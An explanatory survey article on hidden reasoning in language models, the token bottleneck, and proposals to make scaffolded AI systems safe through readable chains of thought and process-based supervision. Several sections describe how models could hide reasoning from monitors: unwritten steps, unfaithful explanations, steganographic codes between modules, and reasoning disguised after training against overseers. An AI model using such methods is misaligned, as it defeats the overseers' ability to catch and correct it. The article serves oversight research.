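# Hidden reasoning inside language models and the safety of systems built from them

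## Forward passes, written reasoning and scaffolds

Hidden reasoning in a language model is computation that shapes the model's output but that a person reading the text cannot see or cannot recognise for what it is. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers now build larger systems by calling such a model many times. One call drafts a plan, another searches the web, another checks the result, and ordinary text passes between them. Some researchers consider this a safety advantage because a person can read the text and stop the system when a step looks wrong. This only works if the text contains the reasoning that matters, which depends partly on how the models compute.

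### One question through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions, so the activations at the final "is" can include information from "Dallas" and "capital". The second, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, processes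 each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software samples one. The whole process, from the prompt to one new token, is a forward pass. The software then adds the new token, "Austin", to the text and begins the next forward pass.

The question takes two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model might have worked it out internally, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make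 "Austin" a more likely answer. When the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

So one forward pass contained a real intermediate step that nobody reading the text would see, although a memorised shortcut ran alongside it. This example doesn't show how common such steps are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

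### Which way information can flow

We can picture a transformer's computation as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that the activations in each cell depend only on the cells below it and those below and to the left. Layer 10 at the fiftieth token can therefore use what layer 9 computed at the twentieth, but not what layer 30 computed there, even though that computation finished long before.

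Mozer and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a story about Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about suitable footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as if the bank were a river bank. But when then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it replied that this was "highly likely". An experiment by Lepori and colleagues (2025) on a smaller Google model, Gemma2-9B, suggests why. At the word "bank", the early layers represented a mixture of both meanings, and the river meaning became dominant only in the late layers. The early layers could not use that result when processing later words, so the usual association between banks and cash machines could prevail there. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but the restriction that caused it is part of the architecture.

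Information from the upper layers can return to the lower layers only through the sampled token, which enters the next forward pass at the bottom, where every layer can use it. This narrow route is called the token bottleneck. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on models that would reason in raw activations instead of words, describes how information is lost twice, first when the model reduces its activations to a distribution over tokens, and again when sampling keeps a single token from that distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, while the activations at one position consist of thousands of numbers.

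It is easy to overstate. The model does not forget everything except 17 bits at each step, because attention still reaches the activations at earlier positions. To save work, the software even stores the parts of them that attention needs. What the bottleneck restricts is the length of a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Mozer and colleagues write such a chain as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t): a new state s_t depends on the previous state and on the latest input x_t. Each new state has to sit higher in the stack than the last, and eventually the stack runs out. Some chains escape this, because the repeated steps collapse into one simpler calculation that a model can learn to do at once. In general, though, the longest stretch a standard transformer can compute without producing readable text is proportional to its number of layers, according to Redwood Research's *An operationalization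 of opaque serial depth*. (Looped transformers, which run some of their layers several times per token, stretch that limit.)

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Suppose a model has sixty layers and each step of a problem takes ten (the numbers are invented). The model can do at most six steps in one forward pass. If it writes down the result of the sixth step, that result becomes input to the next forward pass, where the model can use all sixty layers again. The length of the text then limits how many steps it can do.

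Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, gives an example of written reasoning in an article of September 2026. Asked for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21, a model first tries 5 and 5, writes that the product is 25, then tries 3 and 7. The model uses the written attempts as a scratch pad. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long passages like this before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide calls these passages "internal reasoning tokens", which can mislead because they are text, and quite different from activations.

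A model can use a written result in later steps, but nothing forces it to. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to respond "higher" or "lower" to guesses. The fast version, which wrote no reasoning, indicated that its number was below 41 and then that it was above 70. The version with written reasoning wrote down 42 as its number, but replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

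The one-way grid is why this matters for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that a sufficiently long series of dependent steps must at some point pass through the chain of thought, which then acts as the model's working memory. For hard enough tasks, the model therefore has to write out some of its reasoning. The architecture does not ensure that a person can understand what the model writes. For that, the paper relies on the observation that models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so tend to use words roughly as people do, though a model could in principle give its tokens quite different meanings.

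### A scaffold with four modules

A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a language model many times and passes text between the calls. Each call, or each role the model plays, is a module. For example, a town council that wants to know whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones might put the question to a scaffold with four modules.

| Module | Text it receives | Text it hands on |
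|---|---|---|
| Planner | The council's question | A list of sub-questions: costs over ten years, range in winter, charging at the depot |
| Researcher | One sub-question at a time | A short note with sources, after searching the web |
| Writer | The question, the plan and the notes | A one-page recommendation |
| Checker | The draft and the notes | A list of claims that the notes do not support |

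If the checker finds a problem, the scaffold sends the draft back to the writer. Otherwise it sends the page to the council. The scaffold is code that a programmer can read line by line, and it does no thinking itself.

Each module has its own context, which is the text a call starts from. The researcher's call starts from a sub-question and some instructions, and includes none of the activations from the planner's call. The researcher therefore can't use anything the planner computed but did not write, even when both modules run on the same model.

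Commercial systems look much like this. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one in which a lead agent writes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates several researchers, each with its own context, and a final module matches claims to sources. Early versions had trouble because text was the only link between the agents. When given an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one researcher looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

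An overseer of the bus scaffold has access to every message between modules, every search query and every page returned, but may not read them all. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as chats. For privacy reasons, it monitors the agents' patterns of decisions and interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations.

Whether the overseer can also see each module's chain of thought depends on who runs the model. OpenAI has hidden most of the raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1, as Raschka points out. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to models that anyone can download and run, confirms that the company's hosted models do not provide it. An overseer who runs a downloaded model can see all of its reasoning. Even then, a module's reasoning usually isn't passed to other modules.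 The same guide tells developers to drop a model's earlier reasoning from its context once it has given a final answer and the conversation moves on. In the bus example, the checker receives the writer's draft but not the reasoning behind it.

Someone who runs the model can record its activations, but these are lists of numbers, and interpreting them takes tools like those that Lindsey and colleagues built. An outside customer cannot record the activations at all.

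### Three ways inspection can miss reasoning

The simplest case is reasoning that the model never wrote down. The planner might leave charging at the depot off its list, and the overseer would see a shorter list with no record of the reason. The omission need not be malicious. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, although the word was not in the prompt. This unwritten diagnosis determined the model's choice. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model preferred to ask about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

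Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested for hidden reasoning by measuring how accurately 13 models answered with no written reasoning, on tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers. In some runs they placed meaningless filler before the answer, such as a list of animal names that was the same for every problem. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points for some models. The filler gives the model more positions to compute in but carries no results back to the early layers, so the model can do more computation in parallel but not a longer sequence of steps. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on the task it was openly doing.

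Some of the gain may not come from reasoning. In one multiplication test with an open model, Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the researchers blocked the filler positions from using any information from the question. Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler would get real misbehaviour past a monitor, but their results support a warning from Korbak and colleagues that when a task does not require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the reasoning was harmless.

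Written reasoning can also misreport how a model reached its answer. For example, the writer might recommend one manufacturer because its name came first in the researcher's notes, while its chain of thought gives price as the reason. This false explanation may be worse for the overseer than none, because it discourages further questions. Lindsey and colleagues state that written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reports what actually produced the answer. One way to test it is to change something that should not matter, such as the order of the notes, and see whether the recommendation changes without the order appearing among the stated reasons.

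Finally, reasoning may be encoded, meaning that it is on the page in a form its reader does not recognise. The researcher's note, for example, could favour electric buses through its choice of synonyms, in a pattern that the writer picks up but a person does not. When the coded text looks ordinary, so that nobody suspects a second message, the technique is called steganography. A less deceptive form is a private shorthand, which may read as gibberish but at least shows an overseer that something is wrong. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models drifted away from legible English when training rewarded only their results.

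All three differ from a simple oversight by the checker. If the checker misses a plain statement in the note that the buses lose half their range in the cold, the scaffold needs a better one.

Current ways of scoring chains of thought detect unwritten steps and gibberish better than reasoning unrelated to how the model reached its answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage and legibility. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output, and legibility is whether an unaided person could fully understand it. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(coverage × legibility), so a zero on either makes the total zero. Unwritten steps lower the coverage grade and gibberish lowers the legibility grade. When Anwar and colleagues trained an open model from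 OpenAI to keep its reasoning short, its average score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. But a clear and complete argument could earn full marks on both even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

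## The argument that visible steps make a scaffold safe

In 2022 and 2023 several researchers argued that scaffolds could be a safer route to powerful AI than a single network trained only to get results. Much of the background comes from *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit. It distinguishes two ways of supervising an AI system. Developers can supervise outcomes, adjusting every part of the system according to how good the final result is. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, was trained this way. One of its three networks looks like a model of the game, but training tuned all three together for reward, so that network need not represent the game in a way a person would recognise. Developers can also supervise the process, giving each part a job that people understand and judging it on that job alone. To find out whether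 iron supplements are worth taking, for example, one part might search for studies, another discard those that are not randomised trials, and another summarise the rest.

One of Ought's reasons was practical. Nobody can train a system on vaccine policy results that will take decades to appear, but people can check the reasoning behind the policy now. The other reason was that a system never trained on a measure of success doesn't learn to cheat on it, which Ought called "safety by construction". According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote about the idea, credited it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

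### Four premises

No single text from those years states the whole argument. Put together, the proposals rest on four premises:

1. Powerful AI systems will consist of language-model calls that pass text to one another.
2. No single call can do the dangerous reasoning on its own.
3. The text means the same to the other modules as it does to the person reading it.
4. Someone competent reads the text and can stop the system.

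Suppose the planner in the bus scaffold steered the council towards a particular manufacturer. If premise 2 failed, it could work out the whole scheme inside one call and pass on an innocent-looking list of sub-questions. If premise 3 failed, the list could contain instructions that the researcher detects but a person does not. If premise 4 failed, the scheme could be written in plain English in a log that nobody opens. Premise 1 is a forecast about what developers will build. If it is wrong, the rest of the argument might still be sound but would apply to systems that few people use.

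A "single call" to a reasoning model can now produce thousands of tokens of chain of thought, each from its own forward pass. The reasons people gave for premise 2 concern what a model can do without writing anything, so they don't apply to a long call. With today's models, the overseer therefore has to read the messages between modules and also the chains of thought, which outside customers often can't read.

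### What each proposal assumes

"Externalized reasoning oversight", which Tamera Lanham proposed in August 2022, places the strictest demands on visible reasoning. It applies even to a single model. The model writes out its reasoning, and software scans it for deception or power-seeking before any action goes ahead. For this to work, the reasoning has to include every important step, mean what it appears to mean, and produce the answer. Lanham proposed developing tests for these properties and then building models that pass them, without assuming that existing models already would. One suggestion was to use fewer layers, so that the model can do less reasoning without writing it down. Another was to train a second network to guess the answer from the model's activations halfway through its reasoning, and to penalise the model whenever the guess was right.

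Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building AI systems from parts that each think roughly as a person does and have roughly a person's limits. Conjecture, an AI safety company, used "Magic" to mean computation that works but that nobody understands, and proposed to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it is. The test is whether these systems could replace the people in any scheme and leave it behaving much as before. The proposal needs a strong version of premise 2, since an unexpectedly capable part would ruin it, but it does not need premise 1 as a forecast. Conjecture admitted that its route to general AI was slower than the usual one, so developers would have to choose it for its safety. It also kept most of the technical details private, which makes it hard to judge how anyone would build such parts.

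Eric Drexler's proposal in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) does not rely on premise 2. In an "open agency", some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small pieces with budgets and deadlines. Drexler stressed that these are roles, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of them. A planner can do any amount of private reasoning, but it has to produce a plan that another system can carry out, and a poor explanation is a reason to reject the plan. Safety then depends on the critics, which have to be independent of the planner and good enough to notice a plan that reads well but serves some other purpose.

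Seth Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) relies on premise 1 more than any other proposal. Herd, who had studied how the brain controls its own thinking for about twenty years, was writing just after the release of AutoGPT, a program that calls GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal set by the user. Herd argued that a language model alone gets one forward pass to make a decision and cannot stop to think or look something up first. A scaffold can add this ability, along with a memory of earlier steps. The resulting system would do much of its thinking in English, and users could explicitly include "harm minimisation" among its goals. Herd expected economic incentives to push development this way, but warned that the cost of so many model calls might drive developers towards processing that does not use language. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential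 catastrophe* (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a related argument that researchers were paying such systems too little attention.

### Christiano's case for language-model agents

In the summer of 2023 Christiano called language-model agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He meant agents built from parts that each solve a task people can understand, connected by interfaces people can understand. Such an agent pursues a goal through individual steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. Nobody has to define a measurable target that the system could game.

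A better scaffold also lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano thought this would reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect its own goals. He thought that risk grows with the complexity of whatever developers train end to end (as one piece, on the final result).

Christiano wrote that, at a fixed level of ability, a system is safer the more it relies on the scaffold and the less it relies on a larger model. This comparison can hold even if a single call isn't harmless. He made exceptions for systems trained end to end and for systems whose calls are just "cogs in the Turing machine", with no job that a person could describe.

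Promoting agents may speed up AI now, but Christiano argued that it could also slow later progress, because easy improvements to scaffolds pile up and arrive in a rush if investors neglect them. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now through better agents might slow it by half a day later, though anything from 0 to 0.9 days was plausible. He also guessed that an extra day later, when AI is more powerful and more people are working on its risks, might be worth twice as much as a day now. On those guesses, the gain and the loss cancel out (0.5 × 2 = 1). Christiano was therefore hesitant to accelerate agents on purpose, and used the argument mainly to defend publishing what existing agents can and can't do.

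| Proposal | 1. Calls joined by text | 2. Limit on a single call | 3. Plain meaning | 4. Competent reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Needed for wide effect | Helps by degrees | Needed | Needed for each step |
| Lanham | One model's written reasoning will do | Needed, in the strictest form | Needed | Needed, but can be software |
| Conjecture | A choice, not a forecast | Needed, at about human level | Needed | Needed |
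| Drexler | Needs separate roles and written plans | Not needed | Needed for plans | Needed, with independent critics |
| Herd | Needed | Helps by degrees | Needed | Needed, with some self-checking |
| Christiano | Needed for wide effect | Helps by degrees | Needed | Needed |

Where the table entry is "helps by degrees", a more capable single call makes the system less safe but doesn't defeat the case for it. Every proposal fails if premise 3 fails completely, because weak parts and careful reading help little when the words no longer mean what they appear to mean.

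### The Translucent Thoughts hypotheses

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed defence of the first two premises in March 2023, in the form of three "Translucent Thoughts" hypotheses:

- The first AGIs will have large language models at their core. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Roger meant systems able to automate all cognitive tasks.)
- A language model cannot find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass.
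- Language models will solve complex tasks by writing English text, either as a chain of thought or as prompts for other models.

Roger put the probability of all this at around 20%, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2030.

Roger argued that language models would be at the core because text is the only material from which networks can learn to reason and plan reasonably efficiently. Vision systems are bad at planning, and search programs like those that mastered Go can't evaluate plans in the real world. A network trained end to end on many kinds of data would either plan in language or lose out to one that did. But Roger pointed out that language models had not looked promising five years earlier, and that something else might overtake them just as quickly.

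The hypothesis about a single forward pass depends on an estimate of depth. Roger expected models to stay limited to about one step per layer, because transformers owe their efficient training to computing each layer at all positions at once. How many layers might a model have by 2030? Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 80. In several families of models, the number of layers grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.3. Roger took as an upper limit a model that needs 10³³ operations to train, a billion times as many as one of Chinchilla's size. It would have some 3,000 trillion parameters, and therefore about

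80 × (3,000 trillion / 70 billion)^0.3 ≈ 2,000 layers.

Other fits to the same kind of data gave 1,270 and 1,820, and Roger called the whole extrapolation highly speculative.

Two thousand steps did not seem enough to Roger for a plan to defeat humanity. A human neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and people need minutes to think up a complex deception, so they use more than 100,000 steps in a row. Roger also did not think training could build such a plan into the model as a reflex, because a model gets no reward for carrying out the first one per cent of a takeover.

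The comparison with neurons is loose. Roger acknowledged that a trained network might need far fewer steps than a brain does. A model vastly better than people at hacking might not need a long plan at all. New architectures could also add depth. Even so, a limit on depth remains a standard reason for optimism, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a later talk, lists it first.

The estimate also concerns only the most extreme danger. Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred preeclampsia within a few dozen layers, without writing the diagnosis down, and a module could do real damage with an inference of that size. The risk of lesser harms depends on how much reasoning models actually do without writing it out, which researchers have since measured.

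Roger estimated how much a model gains by reasoning in English. A model that writes can do up to (layers × tokens) steps in a row, so even if only one token in ten is useful, 4,000 tokens allow 400 times as many steps as the model has layers. Roger doubted that models without the token bottleneck would do better, because choosing a single token removes noise, commits the model to one line of thought, and produces text that resembles its training data. To reason in raw activations or a private code, the model would have to build new circuits, guided by a reward that comes only after thousands of steps. The main doubt about this argument was that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, might be powerful enough to build those circuits anyway.

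Roger defined "English" broadly, to include any language with plenty of human text, even if training packs the text with information people can't read. So the hypotheses support premises 1 and 2 but leave 3 and 4 open. The 20% is therefore not the probability that such systems are safe, and Roger wrote that they are "not safe by default".

Roger set a weaker requirement for the chain of thought than Lanham did. It may skip steps, or give reasons that played no part in the answer, as long as the model can't do the most dangerous tasks without writing down some of its working. Bad explanations would give overseers false alarms, but a plan to defeat humanity would still have to appear in the text they read.

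### Would training on results replace the visible steps?

Ought had already conceded the main difficulty with premise 1, which is that developers can almost always improve a system on a chosen measure by training it end to end, and after enough of this training the parts no longer make sense separately. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained as a whole had beaten more structured systems by a wide margin. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system could include a module that rejects any change that would make a part's role less clear. One commenter asked why the system's owners would include this module when they were under pressure to improve results. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to compete on cost. For example, a company that makes robot arms can buy a general vision network and a general movement network, whose developers spread the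 cost of training over many customers.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pressed the objection against Christiano, writing that splitting tasks up in ways people understand rarely improved performance and that AutoGPT did not really work. He said OpenAI's programming model Codex seemed to solve problems in one go, in a way that looked alien to a human programmer. He argued that the quickest way to better agents would be more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would produce systems that are especially hard to audit.

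Christiano replied that models do much better when they write one sentence after another, as a person would, and that this ability came almost entirely from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected the advantage of written reasoning over immediate answers to grow, and expected models trained end to end to keep using steps that at least looked understandable. Christiano was less sure about splitting a task between calls that don't see one another's context, and gave a 50% chance that this would help about as much as chain of thought had. Another participant cited Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent whose developers had shown that separate parts of its scaffold each contributed to its performance. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a large lab would get further with more training and a thinner scaffold.

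Each view has proved partly right. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning, which produced today's reasoning models. Christiano had guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference, and he underestimated it. But these models still write out long and mostly readable reasoning, and Anthropic's research system still divides its work among modules whose jobs are easy to describe. So far, the visible steps have survived training on results. The original proposals mostly aimed to avoid that kind of training, and without that protection the argument depends more on premise 3.

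Christiano's own plan also gives reason to doubt premise 2. He proposed using chain of thought and decomposition to get better answers, then training the model to produce those answers directly. He preferred a form of reinforcement learning in which an overseer judges a proposed action without waiting for its consequences, because pure imitation of human reasoning would probably not be competitive. Training a model to answer directly moves the written steps inside it. Christiano accepted that, for questions of any fixed difficulty, written reasoning would become less faithful as models learned to answer directly. The safety argument then requires dangerous tasks to remain harder than whatever models have learned to do without writing out the steps.

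### Would optimised text keep its plain meaning?

A commenter on Lanham's proposal predicted that if developers reward a model for correct conclusions, its words will drift from their ordinary meanings. The model gains by packing more information into each token than people do, and by expressing vague correlations that people have no words for. Developers could penalise text that differs too much from human writing, but the model might then produce text that only looks like human reasoning.

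The writer Gwern Branwen described how training on human ratings could have a similar effect. Hidden information lets a model think for longer without using up visible tokens, and better answers get better ratings. Developers might tolerate this because it makes the model more accurate. Later models could then learn the code from AI-written text on the internet.

Ought's approach suggests never training the modules on the overall result. If each module learns only from human examples and feedback on its own short task, it gains nothing from a code that another module understands. This works only for developers who can do without end-to-end training. Roger offered several remedies for other developers, and expected all of them to be hard. Developers could alter the text between modules so that little hidden information gets through, or use detectors to look for codes. They could also restrict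 reinforcement learning to a few steps or to a small part of the network, such as the last layer, in the hope that this is too little for the network to learn to encode and decode hidden information.

In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant suggested replacing human ratings with answers written by experts. A model that learns only to predict human text has little use for a code for passing messages to itself, because it wrote none of the text it reads. Another participant agreed but estimated that a trillion tokens of expert writing would take a million experts writing a million tokens each, and would cost at least a hundred billion dollars. It would cost less if experts wrote only enough for a short final stage of training, but that may not be enough to produce the most powerful systems.

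These replies are mostly ways to avoid optimising the text or to interfere with it afterwards. They give no reason to think that the text keeps its meaning when developers do optimise it. Researchers have since turned to experiments to find out whether it does.

### Who reads the text, and what they can catch

In Roger's sketch of a safe system, thousands of model calls exchange text much faster than people can read it. Software summarises the traffic and flags anything unusual. For critical tasks, several independent teams inspect each message before it goes to the next module, and the system pauses whenever it comes up with a new concept, so that people can work out what the concept means.

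The overseeing software would have to miss very few deceptive plans. Suppose the system writes one an hour and the software misses one in a million. Over ten years, or about 87,600 hours, the chance that at least one plan gets through is roughly 8%. If developers retrain the model on each plan they catch, so that the next one takes 1% longer to appear, the system writes fewer than 700 plans in the same period and the risk drops below 0.07%. But Lanham had warned that a model trained against its overseers may learn to disguise its reasoning. The software might then find fewer plans because the model was hiding more of them. In that case, retraining would make premise 4 easier to meet but undermine premise 3.

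John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that there may be no deceptive plan to catch. Most of the extinctions people have caused were accidental, through deforestation or pesticides. An AI system could likewise pursue a large project without considering the people it would harm, and the overseer would have to foresee the harm unaided. Lanham replied that the proposal was meant to catch reasoning that people would reject, and that other dangers needed other methods. Someone else suggested that a range of models could look for side effects, and do so in writing too. Wentworth answered that overseers would not know all the right questions to ask, and that they could rely on the models to suggest questions only if they could already trust the models' judgement about what people value. An overseer might, for example, read a whole design for a fusion power plant, understand it as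 the modules do, and still not see what is wrong with it.

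## How deep a computation can run before it must be written down

Roger's estimate of 2,000 layers matters only if there is a limit to how many steps a model can take in a row before it has to write something down. Complexity theorists have proved versions of this claim, and other researchers have worked out how to measure the longest chain of hidden steps that a given design allows.

### Why a fixed number of layers runs out

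Five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list of 128 rearranges all five. One person can find where each cup ends up by following the instructions in order, which takes 128 steps because each step needs the result of the one before. Many helpers working at the same time can do it in seven rounds. In the first round, one helper combines instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, another combines 3 and 4, and so on, which leaves 64 rearrangements. Each later round halves the number again, until only one is left after the seventh.

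A transformer can do many operations in parallel because each layer processes all the tokens at once. But its number of layers is fixed, while the number of rounds needed goes up by one each time the list doubles in length, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the model can perform. Some tasks avoid this problem. One attention layer can count how often a word occurs by collecting information from every position at once, because the order doesn't matter. Order does matter for the cups, and nobody knows how to get the answer in a fixed number of rounds.

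### Theorems about models with and without written steps

Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input length n. If the standard conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is true, the cup problem is outside this class. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much written steps add to what a transformer can solve.

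| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more: at most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that is a power of n |

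The last two rows rest on a proof that an idealised transformer needs only t written steps to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This transformer's numbers become more precise as the input gets longer, each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects, and the normalisation of activations is more flexible than usual. Written steps may therefore give real models less power than the theorem implies.

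In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed fixed-precision numbers, as on real hardware, and found a tighter limit. Without written steps, such a model can't tell whether a long enough string of ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. With T written steps, it can carry out any circuit of T gates, because each token records one gate's output for later forward passes to use. The proof puts the circuit's wiring in the position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, so it needs a different model for each input length. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

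Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem. The models solved it with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained some models to predict the intermediate results but did not let them read those results back. These models still did poorly.

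### What the theorems leave open

The limits apply to inputs that grow without end. Combining a million cup instructions in pairs takes only 20 rounds, so the theorems do not rule out an 80-layer model that tracks all of them in one forward pass.

They also concern the worst case, so a problem counts as unsolvable even if the model gets nearly all inputs right. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at average accuracy. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy a fixed-depth circuit can reach on random inputs. For a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, the ceiling for long lists is 1 in 60, no better than guessing (again assuming the standard conjecture).

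Small transformers behaved as this predicts. Models with four layers, trained to write down the arrangement after each instruction, solved every list of up to 128 instructions. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 possible arrangements (1.7%). Models trained without written steps could follow about 8 instructions with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

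The eight-layer model managed nearly fourteen steps, though Roger had expected about one per layer. It presumably learned to combine instructions in groups. The number of steps per layer therefore depends on the task, and counting layers can underestimate how much a model computes in one pass.

Training can also leave a model far below the ceiling. He and colleagues tried a related task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly, but their models without written steps scored 25% at 128 instructions. They then gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, the 60-arrangement problem in words. With four instructions, it was right 62% of the time when it could reason in writing and at most 3% when it could not. Limited depth can't explain this failure, because four steps fit easily into a model with dozens of layers, and the model did just as badly on versions with a ceiling of 100%.

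For most practical tasks, nobody knows how deep a computation can run before the model must write it down. On competition mathematics, deleting open models' written reasoning before they answered lowered their scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from interrupting models trained to reason at length. So today's models probably do less hidden reasoning than their layers allow, and better training could increase it without changing the architecture.

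### Counting gates instead of layers

The simplest way to compare the depth of real designs is to count layers, but it's unclear what counts as a layer, such as whether a normalisation step does. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead breaks the computation down into gates, each of which adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a simple function to one. An artificial neuron with four inputs, for example, has a depth of 4: one step to multiply the inputs by their weights, two to add the four products in pairs, and one to apply the activation function.

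The depth of a function f is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes it:

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P)).

The circuit must also be reasonably small. Otherwise, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest path through a computation between one point a person can read, such as a token of text, and the next. A system can have a very long computation overall and still have a low opaque serial depth, and they want developers to aim for this combination.

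How deep a computation can run before it must be written down depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests for a given point. The first is whether a person who sees only that point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The second is whether training shaped the point to imitate human text or to look good to people, without strong pressure towards anything else. They leave the final decision to judgement.

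Redwood Research turned the second test into a stricter rule. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can produce only symbols that got their meaning in this way, apart from a few with an obvious function, such as an end-of-text marker.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats these symbols as some other kind of data.

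The rule is based on the idea that people can read a chain of thought because the model learned its words from people. This no longer holds if developers add symbols that never had a human meaning or use ordinary words as containers for activations. The third condition is meant to prevent that use of ordinary words. Developers also may not adjust the symbols directly, by passing error signals back through them during training, to make them more useful to later layers.

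The two versions give different depths for some designs, such as one where the model passes on a weighted mixture of possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call this mixture readable, since it consists of ordinary tokens. Redwood Research would not, because the human text the model learned from contains no such mixtures. The same system can therefore be thousands of times deeper under Redwood's version.

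### The formula and an example

Redwood Research also changed the gates. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer this gives approximately

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

Here L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

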